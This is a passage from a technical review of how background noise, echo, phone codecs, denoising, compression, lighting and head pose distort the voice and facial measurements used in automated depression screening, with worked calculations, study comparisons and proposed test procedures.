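A microphone records the speaker together with the room and other nearby sounds, and software has to compute the vocal cues from that mixture. Background talk, echo, compression and a change of phone can all mask a cue or create a false one. They probably explain part of the instability that Cohen and colleagues found between recordings of the same patient. Yet researchers rarely test systems where such disturbances occur. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues found that only 8% of 37 evaluations of voice-based screening took place in a working clinic or in the community.

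### Signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) expresses the power of the speech relative to the power of the noise, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(speech power / noise power).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB the two are equal. At 5 dB, the speech has 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the power of the noise, so noise makes up about 24% of the power in the recording.

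Moving away from the microphone lowers the SNR, because the speech gets weaker while the background stays the same. Without echo, each doubling of the distance lowers it by about 6 dB. If the SNR is 20 dB when someone is 20 cm from a phone, it falls to about 8 dB when they lean back to 80 cm. Speaking softly also lowers the SNR. If depressed people speak 3 dB more quietly than others in the same room, their recordings have an SNR 3 dB lower, and noise distorts their measurements more.

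Recordings that researchers treat as clean also contain noise. *Data Collection for Automatic Depression Identification in Spanish Speakers* reports that the makers of most depression speech datasets have neglected audio quality. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection*, measured an SNR of about 15 dB in recordings of 1,223 Chinese adolescents. Adding noise at an SNR of 20 dB to such a recording lowers its overall SNR to about 13.8 dB, but researchers usually report only the SNR of the added noise.

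### How software computes the vocal features

Most programs cut a recording into short overlapping frames. *Low-burden speech-based screening of depressive symptoms using ultra-short speech samples* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes 25-millisecond frames that start 10 milliseconds apart as common in speech recognition. At 16,000 samples a second, each frame holds 400 samples.

Pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds open and close. A common way to measure it is to compare a stretch of sound with a delayed copy of itself and find the delay at which the two match best. For a voice at 125 Hz, that delay is 8 milliseconds. Noise weakens the match, so the program may report half or double the true pitch, or no pitch at all. These jumps can make a flat voice seem more varied while barely changing its average pitch. If other people are talking in the background, the program may also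 follow the wrong speaker.

Jitter measures how much the length of one vocal cycle differs from the next, and shimmer does the same for the height of the cycles. For cycle lengths T,

jitter = average of |Tᵢ − Tᵢ₊₁| / average of T.

Cycles of 8.00 and 8.04 milliseconds differ by 0.04 milliseconds, or 0.5%. At 16,000 samples a second, samples are 0.0625 milliseconds apart, which is more than this difference. The program has to estimate where between samples each cycle begins, and a little noise is enough to move the estimate. Noise therefore tends to raise both jitter and shimmer.

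The harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR) compares the part of the sound that repeats from cycle to cycle with the part that does not. If r is the repeating share of the power,

HNR = 10 · log₁₀(r / (1 − r)).

A clear voice with r = 0.99 has an HNR of 20 dB, and breathy or hoarse voices score lower. Steady hiss at an SNR of 5 dB lowers the same voice's HNR to about 4.8 dB, because hiss from a fan reduces r just as air escaping through the vocal folds does.

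To compute MFCCs, a program measures the power of each frame in frequency bands that are wider at high frequencies, roughly matching human hearing. It takes the logarithm of each band's power and condenses the results into a set of numbers, often 13 or 20. If a loud band has a power of 100 and a quiet band a power of 1, adding noise with a power of 1 to each raises the loud band by 0.04 dB and the quiet band by 3 dB, so noise makes the spectrum look flatter.

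A microphone that favours some frequencies multiplies each band by a fixed factor, which the logarithm turns into an added constant. Software can remove this constant by subtracting each coefficient's average over the recording. The subtraction also removes whatever is constant in the speaker's voice, possibly including an effect of depression.

Pause detection usually relies on a loudness threshold. Zheng and colleagues counted as silence anything more than 20 dB below the loudest part of a recording. If the background noise is only 15 dB below that peak, this rule finds no pauses, and a slow, hesitant speaker seems fluent. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* (Otani, Aguiar and colleagues, 2026) instead used a fixed threshold of −40 dB and ignored gaps shorter than 100 milliseconds. With a fixed threshold, a speaker who moves away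 from the phone can fall below it and seem to pause more.

Both teams used their pause detectors to delete the silence. In Otani and colleagues' test recordings, this cut the total duration by 29%, from 4,581 to 3,244 seconds. Deleting silence keeps the software from computing voice features on background noise, but it also discards pause length, one of the better-supported cues to depression. Zheng and colleagues found that performance was only about 3% lower on one-second excerpts than on full recordings. A one-second excerpt can hardly contain a pattern of pauses, so the model has to rely mostly on the spectrum, where much of the damage from noise occurs.

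Learned embeddings replace these hand-designed measures with the internal numbers of a neural network. Developers train networks such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM on large amounts of unlabelled speech by hiding parts of it and having the network predict what is missing. The network then turns each short stretch of a new recording into a long list of numbers. These numbers reflect the speaker as well as the speech; *ParaCalib* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that WavLM embeddings could help to verify a speaker's identity, with an AUC of 0.787. No single number in an embedding stands for something like pause length, so researchers cannot predict which way noise will distort it. They have to run the whole system on noisy recordings and see how its predictions change.

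The other features have more predictable errors. Three of the causes in the table are built into phones and apps. Automatic gain control turns quiet passages up and loud ones down, which makes a soft voice seem less soft. A codec compresses sound for transmission, and traditional telephone codecs drop frequencies above about 3,400 Hz. Noise suppression is meant to remove everything but the speech. Most of the table's entries follow from how programs compute the features, and the phone studies below support some of them.

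| Feature | Background sound | Echo | Greater distance | Automatic gain | Phone codec | Noise suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | More errors and apparent variation | Blurred rises and falls | More errors | Little change | Little change in the average | Gaps in soft speech |
| Jitter | Up | Up | Up | Little change | Up | Either way |
| Shimmer | Up | Up | Up | Up while the gain shifts | Up | Either way |
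| HNR | Down | Down | Down | Little change | Down | Up |
| MFCCs | Flatter spectrum | Sounds spill into later frames | Flatter spectrum | Mainly the overall level | High frequencies missing | Quiet bands emptied |
| Detected pauses | Fewer, shorter | Shorter | Depends on the threshold | Shorter | Depends on how the codec fills silence | Longer |

### Phones, tablets and voicemail

*Acoustic Changes in Voicemail Transmission Induced by Mobile Phones* compared direct recordings of patients' voices with mobile voicemail recordings. Average pitch was nearly the same, at 126.7 Hz and 126.5 Hz (p = 0.313). One measure of jitter rose from 0.34% to 0.46%, still within the normal range. Shimmer rose from 2.64% to 6.19%, above the study's 3% upper limit for normal. A system that relied on shimmer could therefore mistake distortion from the phone network for a voice problem. Pitch is more robust because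 the sound still repeats at the same interval after the codec removes some frequencies.

*Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* found the same pattern in smokers, with higher shimmer and a lower HNR on smartphones than on a separate audio recorder. It concluded that a single phone recording could wrongly suggest an unhealthy voice, but that phones are usable for following changes over time. This supports comparing each patient's recordings with their own earlier ones, preferably made on the same phone.

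Other evidence is more favourable to phones. *Using Crowd-Sourced Speech Data to Study Socially Constrained Variation in Nonmodal Phonation* cites a study in which several Apple and Samsung phones gave pitch and HNR values similar to those from laboratory microphones. Transmission may partly explain the conflict, since voicemail adds compression that a recording stored on the phone may avoid. Distance and device model also matter. In *Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts*, an iPad placed 45 cm from the source gave highly variable pitch measurements. The researchers had only one unit of each device, so they could not tell whether the problem was with the model or that particular iPad.

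Noise can also change how people speak. *Low-cost contact microphones for bedside voice assessment* compared four devices in quiet, in background talk and in hospital noise. On a headset microphone, average pitch rose from 188 Hz in quiet to 196 Hz and 198 Hz in the two kinds of noise, and its standard deviation rose from 26 to 32 Hz in hospital noise. Pitch also rose on an accelerometer, which senses vibration rather than airborne sound, so the speakers had probably raised their voices, as people usually do in noisy places. A patient on a busy ward may therefore sound livelier, and filtering out the noise would not correct this.

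### What noise does to depression detection

Mitra, Tsiartas and Shriberg (2016), in *Noise and reverberation effects on depression detection from speech*, tested speech features on AVEC 2014 recordings with added noise and echo. MFCCs did far worse when the training and test recordings came from different conditions. Damped oscillator cepstral coefficients, designed for noisy speech, held up much better. Spontaneous speech also seemed more robust than reading aloud. Hand-crafted features such as MFCCs remain the most common input, used in 57% of the evaluations that Muntean-Codrea and colleagues reviewed, so the sensitivity of MFCCs to mismatched recordings still matters.

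Dumpala, Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Training for Depression Detection*, tested whether learned embeddings solve the problem. They trained models on clean speech from 417 people and tested them on 142 others, with seven kinds of disturbance added at 5 dB to the test recordings only. The labels came from a clinical rating scale. The table gives macro F1 in percent. Its last column averages the results for the seven disturbances, without the clean recordings that the paper's own averages include.

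| Input to the model | Clean | Traffic | Echo | Background talk | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 standard voice measures | 63.5 | 51.4 | 44.6 | 33.2 | 41.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 67.7 | 54.3 | 48.2 | 35.8 | 47.2 |
| HuBERT | 69.8 | 55.9 | 49.1 | 36.2 | 48.7 |
| WavLM | 70.9 | 57.2 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 50.2 |

The embeddings still outperformed the standard measures, but all four models lost about 20 points on average. Background talk did the most damage. It reduced F1 for the depressed group to zero in the model using the 88 standard measures, meaning that the model correctly identified no depressed people. Background talk fills pauses and adds loudness and pitch movement, so it may make depressed speech resemble healthy speech.

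In ParaCalib, a system by Li and colleagues, one AI model writes a description of how each utterance sounds, and another converts the description into seven numbers, including speaking rate, pause pattern and vocal energy. A small classifier combines these numbers into one prediction per person. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, macro F1 was 71.9% without added noise and fell to 68.6% at 20 dB, 63.9% at 10 dB and 62.6% at 5 dB.

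The 9.3-point loss at 5 dB is less than half of what Dumpala and colleagues saw, but the tests differ in ways that favour ParaCalib. Li and colleagues drew their noise from a part of the MUSAN sound collection that is separate from its speech, so they did not specifically test background talk. The test set had only 47 people, 14 of them depressed. Even without noise, macro F1 had a standard deviation of 4.9 points across training runs, so the drop at 20 dB may be due to chance. The steady decline is better evidence of a real effect than any single figure.

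For a much larger study, *Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening*, Lu, Harati and colleagues (2024) collected about 16,000 sessions from 11,000 people who spoke to an app. Their acoustic model reached an AUC of 0.779. The AUC did not differ significantly by time of day and differed little across most other user and session characteristics, but it was lower for people aged 26 to 35 (0.752) and for Hispanic users (0.676). They did not split the results by recording quality, phone or software, and they named recording quality as an important subject for future work. The similar results across most user groups therefore do not show that the model tolerates noise.

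Otani and colleagues tested seven models on voice messages that 74 people sent from their own phones. The best model correctly classified 91.67% of the women's recordings on one task, and the best result for men was 80%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers selected them after seeing the test results. False positives recurred in recordings with loud background noise or overlapping speech. Dumpala and colleagues saw the opposite error, with depressed people missed when there was background talk. The direction of the error thus depends on the model and its training recordings, so a clinic cannot assume that noise will always cause the same kind of error.

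Everyday recordings also give weaker results for estimating severity. In *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech*, Emden, Richter and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,151 weekly voice diaries from 284 German-speaking adults. The best single model based on words explained 34% of the variance in depression scores, and the best based on sound explained 6%. A basic version of wav2vec 2.0 did worse than predicting the average score for everyone. Modern speech recognition can often recover words despite noise that spoils acoustic measurements, which may explain part of the gap. The voice may also carry less information about severity than the words do. The study did not vary the noise, so it cannot separate these explanations.

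Sha, Qualter and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Detection*, found even weaker correlations in Bridge2AI, a collection of voice recordings from patients at American specialty clinics in varied conditions. Among 773 people with depression scores, 100 of them positive, the correlations with depression were −0.08 for speaking rate, −0.05 for pitch variability, 0.04 for HNR and −0.02 for jitter. Their classifiers did barely better than guessing. Noise may have hidden the cues, but so may the patients' other illnesses.

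### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to mix recorded noise into copies of the training speech at various SNRs and keep the original labels, so that the model learns to make the same prediction with and without noise. Mitra and colleagues found that MFCCs fail when training and test conditions differ, which suggests that this should help. Training on noisy copies takes more computing time, may lower accuracy on clean speech, and protects mainly against disturbances similar to those in the training set. If the added noise drowns out the vocal cue, the model also learns to link the label with noise.

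Domain adaptation uses unlabelled recordings from the new setting to make their features resemble those of the training data. A clinic has to collect these recordings first. If its patients are depressed more often than the people in the training data, forcing the two sets of features to match can erase a real difference between the two groups. Dumpala and colleagues also object that developers cannot anticipate every change in conditions before they finalise the model.

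The researchers' own remedy is test-time training, which adjusts the model to each new recording. They used AudioMAE, a network that had learned to reconstruct sound with 80% of it hidden. For each test sample, the system again hides 80% of the sound, measures how well the network fills the gaps and adjusts the network over 20 steps, without needing a label. It then makes its prediction and resets the network. Average macro F1 over the seven disturbances rose from 48.7% to 57.7%, recovering a little under half of the loss caused by noise. In background talk it rose from 35.9% to 47.3%, still well below the 69.4% that the unadjusted model reached on clean speech.

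Adjusting the model to each sample takes far more computing than an ordinary prediction. If each seven-second segment counts as a sample, a ten-minute recording needs about 1,700 adjustment steps. *Test-Time Training for Speech* (2023) adjusted only the network's bias terms, a small subset of its parameters, which reduced the memory required and lets the system process several recordings at once. The model still changes from patient to patient, so anyone validating it has to test the whole adjustment procedure.

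A quality gate checks a recording before the model scores it, and requests another or abstains if the quality is too poor. It can check the SNR, distortion from overload and the amount of usable speech. Li and colleagues' results support checking the amount of speech, since the depressed people their system consistently missed had 66 usable utterances on average, against 119 for those it reliably caught. But a gate would turn away people who say little, some of whom are quiet because they are depressed. It would also refuse more people who live in crowded homes or have cheap phones. In the study of smokers, 12 of the 28 phone interviews had better sound quality than the rest, so a strict gate could have excluded more than half of the participants.

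### Why denoising can remove the cue

Speech enhancement, or denoising, tries to remove noise from a recording before the software measures the voice. A classic method, the Wiener filter, estimates the SNR in each frequency band and multiplies the sound there by SNR / (1 + SNR), where SNR is a plain ratio. In a band at 10 dB, the ratio is 10 and the factor is 0.91, which lowers the sound by less than 1 dB. In a band at −10 dB, the ratio is 0.1 and the factor is 0.09, which lowers it by about 21 dB. The filter therefore leaves loud vowels almost unchanged but nearly removes soft word endings and breath.

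Several depression cues lie in those soft sounds. Removing breath noise makes a breathy voice measure as clearer, which hides a possible sign of depression. Cutting off word endings makes pauses seem longer, which can add a false sign. Neural denoisers differ in detail, but many also mask the parts of the spectrum they classify as noise.

Cui and colleagues used such a network to raise the SNR of their recordings from about 15 to 53 dB. They then disguised the voices to protect the speakers' privacy and trained a model to detect suicide risk. With the two best disguises, accuracy was lower on cleaned recordings than on uncleaned ones (66.4% against 68.0%, and 64.4% against 65.8%). Simpler disguises, such as shifting the pitch, worked better after cleaning. No cleaned version matched the model's 70.2% accuracy on the original recordings. The test set had only about 120 people, so a loss of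 about 1.5 points amounts to two people. Because the disguises also changed the voice, the experiment cannot show how much harm the cleaning did by itself.

Denoising can also worsen speech and emotion recognition. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025) found that a denoiser raised the error rates of every medical speech recognition model tested, even on the original recordings, where the increase was 1.32 to 3.19 points. *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation* (2021) reported that emotion recognition performance declined after denoising at some noise levels and suggested that the software had masked emotional information.

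Denoising can still help when the noise is severe. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) tested it on speech recorded inside an MRI scanner. Macro F1 for emotion recognition was 48.5% with conventional signal processing and 56.8% with the best neural denoiser, and sad speech gained most. In recordings this noisy, denoising probably restores more useful information than it removes. A recording that sounds better may not yield a better prediction, so developers should compare predictions with and without denoising at each noise level.

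Recording everyone in the same way avoids some of these trade-offs, but the results may not carry over to people who use their own phones at home. Vilenchik, Cwikel and colleagues (2025), in *Method Matters*, warn that phones, Zoom and WhatsApp each alter the sound differently. They recorded all their patients on an iPad in a quiet room, though they still applied a denoiser.

### A procedure for testing a system in noise

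1. Fix the model and its decision threshold, and use recordings of people who played no part in training. Measure the SNR of these recordings before adding anything.
2. Add steady noise such as a fan, traffic, one competing speaker, the talk of many people, and the echo of a small and a large room. Take the noise from recordings that the developers did not use in training.
3. Test at 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 dB, with several random stretches of noise per person. Calculate speech power only from frames that contain speech. If someone pauses for 40% of a recording, averaging over all of it lowers the apparent speech power by 2.2 dB, and the test then adds less noise to that person's recording than to a fluent speaker's.
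4. Record the same people on several phones, a laptop and a headset at once, at distances such as 20, 45 and 80 cm. Send the same speech through a call, a voicemail and a messaging app, with noise suppression on and off where the device allows it. Include some people who hear real noise while they talk, because added noise cannot reproduce the way they raise their voices.
5. Run the model on segments without speech as well. If it still separates the groups, it is using the recording conditions, a problem that *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) investigates in clinical speech datasets.
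6. For each condition, report sensitivity, specificity and AUC, with confidence intervals from resampling people. Macro F1 alone would not show whether noise causes missed cases or false alarms.
7. Report how many people's results changed from positive to negative or the reverse, and how many depressed and non-depressed people the quality gate refused. Before looking at the results, decide how much loss is acceptable, and set the gate at the lowest SNR that meets that limit.

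## Measuring the face in poor video

Dim light, a turned head or video compression changes the image, and software may record that change as a facial movement. Real movements are often small, and *DIME* (2026), a paper on training face-analysis models, describes them as easily overwhelmed by differences in identity, head position and lighting.

### From an image to a number

Most software measures a face in a chain of steps, and an early error affects everything that follows.

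The software first looks for a face in each frame. In *AFFDEX2 vs Open Source Toolkits*, Bishay (2026) ran three programs on 7,805 videos filmed in uncontrolled settings, about 10.5 million frames. AFFDEX 2.0 and the free toolkit OpenFace 2 each found a face in about 95% of frames, and LibreFace, also free, found one in 83%. Bishay works for iMotions, the company that owns AFFDEX.

Next, the software marks landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the eyes and lips. *OPENFACE 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) reports the average distance between these points and ones marked by people, as a percentage of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. On a standard set of photographs, this error was 5.2% for OpenFace 2 and 2.9% for OpenFace 3. If the outer eye corners are 100 pixels apart, OpenFace 2 misplaces a point by about 5 pixels on average, which is more than the lip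 corner might move in a faint smile. A constant error does little harm because the software can still detect the point's movement, but an error that changes from frame to frame looks like movement.

The software then aligns the face by rotating it and scaling it to a standard size. OpenFace 2 uses 112 by 112 pixels, according to *Quantifying dynamic facial expressions under naturalistic conditions*. If the face was only 50 pixels wide in the video, enlarging it adds no detail. Alignment also removes head movement, one of the more consistent cues to depression, so Guan and Yin recommend storing the head's position separately.

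To estimate action units, OpenFace 2 summarises the direction of the edges in each small patch of the aligned face, then uses a linear model to convert the summary into an intensity from 0 to 5 for each unit. A deepening fold beside the mouth changes the edges there, but so does a shadow. OpenFace 3 replaces these hand-designed summaries with a neural network that was first trained to recognise individual people. As Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAHBU*, OpenFace 3 outputs only whether a unit is present, so a depression model built on intensities cannot simply switch to it.

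The software estimates head pose, which is how far the head is nodding, turning and tilting, often by fitting a three-dimensional face model to the landmarks. It estimates gaze as the direction in which each eye points. Hu and colleagues found an average gaze error of 9.1 degrees for OpenFace 2 and 2.6 degrees for OpenFace 3 on people using laptops. At a distance of 60 cm, 9.1 degrees is nearly 10 cm, enough to mistake a look at an interviewer's eyes for a look at the edge of a small screen. On a harder dataset that covers all directions, the error was 26.7 degrees for OpenFace 2 and 10.6 degrees for OpenFace 3.

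### Agreement with human coders

Researchers check these programs against people trained in the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), the manual that defines the action units. They usually treat the human coder as correct and compute an F1 score for each unit. According to *Discrete Facial Encoding* (2025), even leading systems average an F1 of about 0.7, and they often do much worse on recordings unlike their training data.

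Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) tested FaceReader 9, a commercial program, in *More than just smiling*. They filmed 163 Dutch speakers describing happy events from their lives, in a laboratory with a white backdrop and controlled light. A certified coder spent about 200 hours scoring 264 short clips. Only 10 of FaceReader's 25 action units reached an F1 of 0.65, the minimum the researchers had set. These were the inner and outer brow raisers, cheek raiser, lid tightener, smile (AU12), chin raiser, parted lips, dropped jaw, closed eyes and head turned right.

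That list does not include brow lowering (AU4) or the two mouth movements, AU14 and AU15, that Girard and colleagues linked to depression severity. People telling happy stories may rarely make some of these movements, and F1 tends to be low for rare events. With only one coder, the researchers also could not tell how often the error was the coder's. Even so, a clinic would rarely have better video than this.

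*Quantifying dynamic facial expressions* cites an average concordance of 0.73 between OpenFace 2's intensity estimates and human ratings, for people who were not in the training data. Concordance was 0.85 for AU12 but only 0.39 for AU15. If perfectly coded AU12 and AU15 each had a correlation of −0.30 with depression severity, and the software's errors were unrelated to severity, the measured correlations would be roughly −0.26 and −0.12 respectively. Averaging over many frames would not remove errors that persist throughout a recording.

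*Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* compared FaceReader with two free tools, OpenFace and AFAR, on three databases. The free tools were more accurate overall but, unlike FaceReader, confused AU14 with other movements. The best tool therefore depends on which movements matter for the task.

High percentage agreement can hide these problems. Bhowmick, Shukla and Pandey (2025), in *From recognition to expression*, asked 74 adults in India to pose emotions for selfies, then compared OpenFace's scores with a certified coder's. The two agreed on 70% to 89% of scores, depending on the emotion and group, but this figure is inflated because most action units are absent from any one photograph. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was modest, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6.

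OpenFace also understated strong expressions and overstated still faces. Among people with normal blood pressure, the coder's average intensity for active units was 2.1 in happy faces and 0.2 in neutral ones, while OpenFace gave 1.6 and 0.9. This narrower gap makes it harder to tell a lively face from a blunted one. Agreement with the coder was also lower for people with high blood pressure, possibly because their expressions were weaker. They were also about 16 years older on average, so ageing skin could explain some of the difference.

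### Outside the laboratory

Wu and colleagues ran several free toolkits, including OpenAHBU, which they built, on the same six image collections. The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over action units.

| Test images | OpenFace 2 | OpenFace 3 | Py-Feat | OpenAHBU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D: laboratory, spontaneous | 69.5 | 27.8 | 53.0 | 67.4 |
| DISFA: laboratory, watching a film | 48.0 | 73.1 | 56.9 | 73.5 |
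| RAF-AU: photographs from the internet | 40.3 | 58.1 | 29.3 | 76.7 |
| Aff-Wild2: YouTube videos | 32.8 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 52.6 |
| CK+: laboratory, posed | 22.6 | 23.9 | 24.5 | 30.2 |
| CASME II: laboratory, suppressed expressions | 18.9 | 6.5 | 14.4 | 32.1 |

OpenAHBU has an advantage because Wu and colleagues trained it on other images from all six test collections. Its results could be much worse on a clinic's own videos, which were not in its training data. OpenFace 2 and 3 were also trained on BP4D and DISFA, possibly including some of the people in these tests. The DISFA test has 43,604 frames from only nine people.

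The 27.8 for OpenFace 3 on BP4D is hard to explain, because Hu and colleagues reported 59 to 62 for the same tool on the same collection. The two teams may have prepared the images differently or used different versions of the software. A published score is a poor guide unless the buyer can reproduce it with the version and settings that the product uses.

Scores fall on YouTube videos, but the fall cannot be traced to one cause because those videos differ from laboratory recordings in light, camera, head position and much else. Every toolkit also did badly on CK+, which has posed expressions and controlled lighting, so poor conditions are not the only source of low scores. The tools also struggled with the small facial movements in CASME II, whose participants tried to hide their expressions. This result is more worrying for depression, because many depressed people's faces are also subdued.

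Experiments that change one condition at a time are scarcer, so part of what follows rests on how the software works.

Manokara and colleagues warn that automatic coding can mistake shadows for muscle movement. The shadow an overhead lamp casts under the brows, for example, could look like a frown. *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds* tested a version of FaceReader made for babies and recommends trying out the camera and lighting before collecting data.

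Hu and colleagues grouped photographs by how far the face was turned. One specialised model classified the emotion correctly in 62.7% of faces turned by less than 15 degrees and 57.4% of those turned by more than 45 degrees. OpenFace 3's accuracy fell less, from 60.2% to 58.6%. The test measured emotion labelling, and a model may label emotions correctly while measuring individual action units badly.

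Sariyanidi (2020), in *Can Facial Pose and Expression Be Separated With Weak Perspective*, identified one reason why head position matters. Many programs assume that all parts of the face are equally far from the camera, but the nose is closer than the ears, which distorts the image in a way that depends on the head's position. A program that ignores this can account for the distortion only by adding an expression that is not there. Sariyanidi found severe confusion between head position and expression even when people were not close to the camera.

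**Glasses and masks.** A surgical mask hides the mouth, so AU12, AU14 and AU15 cannot be measured. Glasses can cover the folds around the eyes, and reflections on the lenses can hide the gaze. Hu and colleagues found that OpenFace 2's landmark error rose to 7.1% on a set of photographs that includes covered and blurred faces, but this figure does not isolate the effect of covering. Software may still estimate landmarks on a covered mouth from the rest of the face, so a complete row of output does not prove that the mouth was visible.

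**Skin tone, age and ethnicity.** Bhowmick and colleagues state that OpenFace does worse on Asian faces and low-resolution images, but their description, which mentions surveillance and rival face recognition models, fits a different program with the same name that identifies people. *Evaluating OpenFace* examined that program for forensic use and found that it performed worse on poor images. The warning is therefore weak evidence about the OpenFace that measures action units. Hu and colleagues describe the training data for OpenFace 3 as diverse, but a good average score can hide poor results in a smaller group. A buyer should ask for agreement with human coders broken down by skin tone and age.

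### Talking

Speech moves many of the facial muscles that software uses to measure expression. Vowels open the jaw and part the lips, sounds such as "p" and "m" press the lips together, and a long "ee" stretches them sideways. In the recordings of Manokara and colleagues, the lips parted in 99% of the clips about elation. The researchers could not separate the parting caused by speech from that caused by emotion.

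*HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026) gives an idea of how much speech matters. An audio model based on wav2vec 2.0, the speech network described earlier, reached an F1 of 31.3% for action units on the Aff-Wild2 validation videos. OpenFace 2, which analyzes the face, scored 32.8% in Wu and colleagues' test on videos from the same validation set. The audio model had the advantage of training on similar videos, and guessing that common units are always active also earns some F1. The best systems in the comparison reached 58%.

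A depressed person who says little will show less mouth movement, and a model may treat this as blunted facial expression. Developers can use the audio to mark when the person is speaking, then measure mouth movement separately during speech and silence. Periods when the person is listening are particularly useful, because the person can react to the interviewer without moving their mouth to talk.

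### Compression and the pulse

Some stress systems, including the UBFC-Phys model mentioned earlier, also measure the pulse from video, a method called remote photoplethysmography (rPPG). Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin, which slightly changes the skin's colour. Software averages the colour over many skin pixels, removes changes too slow or too fast to be a pulse, and finds the strongest remaining rhythm. A rhythm of 1.2 cycles per second is a pulse of 72 beats per minute.

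Video compression saves space by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to notice, including much of the remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) signal. Many formats store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, and *A Study of Resolution-Aware Video Compression for Remote Photoplethysmography* notes that rPPG depends on colour variations.

Guan and Yin describe an experiment by Nowara and colleagues on estimating pulse from video of 25 people. The researchers varied the constant rate factor (CRF), a setting that makes files smaller and less detailed as it rises. When people sat still, a model trained on video at CRF 12 had an average error of 1.7 beats per minute on video at the same setting. At CRF 30, its error was 9.5 beats, as large as the rise in pulse that a mildly stressful task might cause. Training on video at CRF 30 cut that error to 3.5 beats. At CRF 36, the error was 8.0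 beats even when the model was trained on video at CRF 36, probably because too little of the signal was left.

These numbers do not apply to facial movement. A smile shifts the lip corners and changes the brightness of the surrounding skin, and it can remain visible after compression that erases the pulse signal. Fine wrinkles and brief movements probably disappear at lighter compression. The effect of a given CRF also depends on the encoder, the resolution and how much of the frame the face fills. The experiment does suggest that developers should train on video compressed the way the clinic's video will be, then measure action units again.

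Even an accurate average pulse may not be enough, because stress researchers often study small differences in the time between beats. At rest, those differences are often only tens of milliseconds, and at 30 frames a second the images are 33 milliseconds apart. Guan and Yin therefore treat the accuracy of the average and the accuracy of beat timing as separate questions.

Movement and talking cause further problems, and talking is unavoidable in an interview about depression. *Non-contact vital-sign monitoring of patients undergoing haemodialysis treatment* recorded 84 dialysis sessions, of which 23 were judged unsuitable for estimating heart rate, partly because patients moved or talked. Skin tone also matters because darker skin absorbs more light. *Video-based heart rate monitoring across a range of skin pigmentations* found an error of about 2 beats per minute, but it tested only 10 people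 under laboratory conditions, so it could not establish that the method works equally well for everyone.

### Dropping bad frames

Researchers commonly delete frames in which the software tracks the face with low confidence, but their rules vary. Kristensen and colleagues removed frames with an OpenFace confidence below 80% and excluded people who had fewer than 90% valid frames. *Quantifying dynamic facial expressions* excluded recordings with more than 0.5% of frames missing and filled the remaining gaps with a straight line between the values on either side. Over a long gap, this method would erase any smile that occurred within it and make the face seem less variable.

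These rules hardly matter in good video. *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults* analysed 56,250 frames of people looking straight ahead, and OpenFace's confidence was 0.98 in more than 99% of them and never below 0.88. In poor video, the rules determine whose behaviour is included in the analysis. Guan and Yin warn of selection bias if the deleted frames are related to symptoms. For example, frames could be deleted because a person is looking down, and depressed people tend to hold their heads lower.

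In an invented example, two people each smile in 10% of the frames where they face the camera and 2% of the frames where they look down. The software's confidence score drops whenever they look down, so the researchers delete those frames.

| Invented example | Depressed person | Other person |
|---|---|---|
| Frames spent looking down | 40% | 5% |
| Smiling, all frames | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Smiling, after deletion | 10% | 10% |
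| Frames kept | 60% | 95% |

Deletion has removed the whole difference in smiling. A rule that requires 90% valid frames would then exclude the depressed person entirely. Suppose this happens to 30 of 100 depressed patients, and the system flags 56 of the remaining 70. The researchers would report a sensitivity of 80%, but the system would have caught only 56% of the depressed patients they recorded.

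In *Illness Severity in Psychotic Disorders Amplifies Anterior Insula's Sensitivity to Unreciprocated Smiles*, Jeganathan, Campbell and colleagues (2025) excluded 6 of 40 patients and 3 of 35 controls because of poor facial data, and two more patients because of poor brain scans. The eight excluded patients were not significantly more ill than the others, but with so few of them, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

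Keeping every frame can also mislead, since a lowered head can produce false readings. Researchers can instead report how many frames they deleted in each group, measure head position separately, and repeat the analysis with different cut-offs. When a system should withhold a patient's score is a clinical question.

### A procedure for testing a system on degraded video

1. Choose the people and fix the software as in the test for noisy speech, but start with high-quality video. Have two certified coders score a sample independently. Manokara and colleagues put the work at 30 to 45 minutes for five seconds of video, so choose the clips in advance.
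2. Make copies of each recording that differ from the original in one respect: darker, lit from one side, blurred, at a lower frame rate, or compressed at several CRF settings. Shrink the face to widths of about 200, 100 and 50 pixels. The same expression then appears in every version, and any change in the measurements comes from the image.
3. Test head position in the same way. The organisers of *FERA 2017* (2017), a competition for action-unit software, used three-dimensional recordings to generate nine views of every video. Without such recordings, film each person with several cameras at once.
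4. Add real conditions that editing cannot reproduce well. Film the same people in a dim room, with their glasses on and off, with a mask, and through the video-call service that the clinic uses.
5. Log the distance, rotation and brightness of the face. The researchers behind *Comparing automated gaze classifiers in infant looking studies* calculated such figures from ordinary webcam video with OpenFace. They allow a clinic to check whether its own recordings fall within the tested range.
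6. For each action unit, report the average shift from the original and the agreement with the coders, separately for speech and silence and by skin tone, age and depression status. If the system measures pulse, record it with a contact sensor at the same time and test the video after transmission.
7. Run the complete system on every version and report changed results as in the test for noisy speech. Calculate sensitivity and specificity twice, once for the recordings that pass the quality rules and once for everyone, with each rejected recording counted as a failure. Repeat this at several confidence cut-offs.

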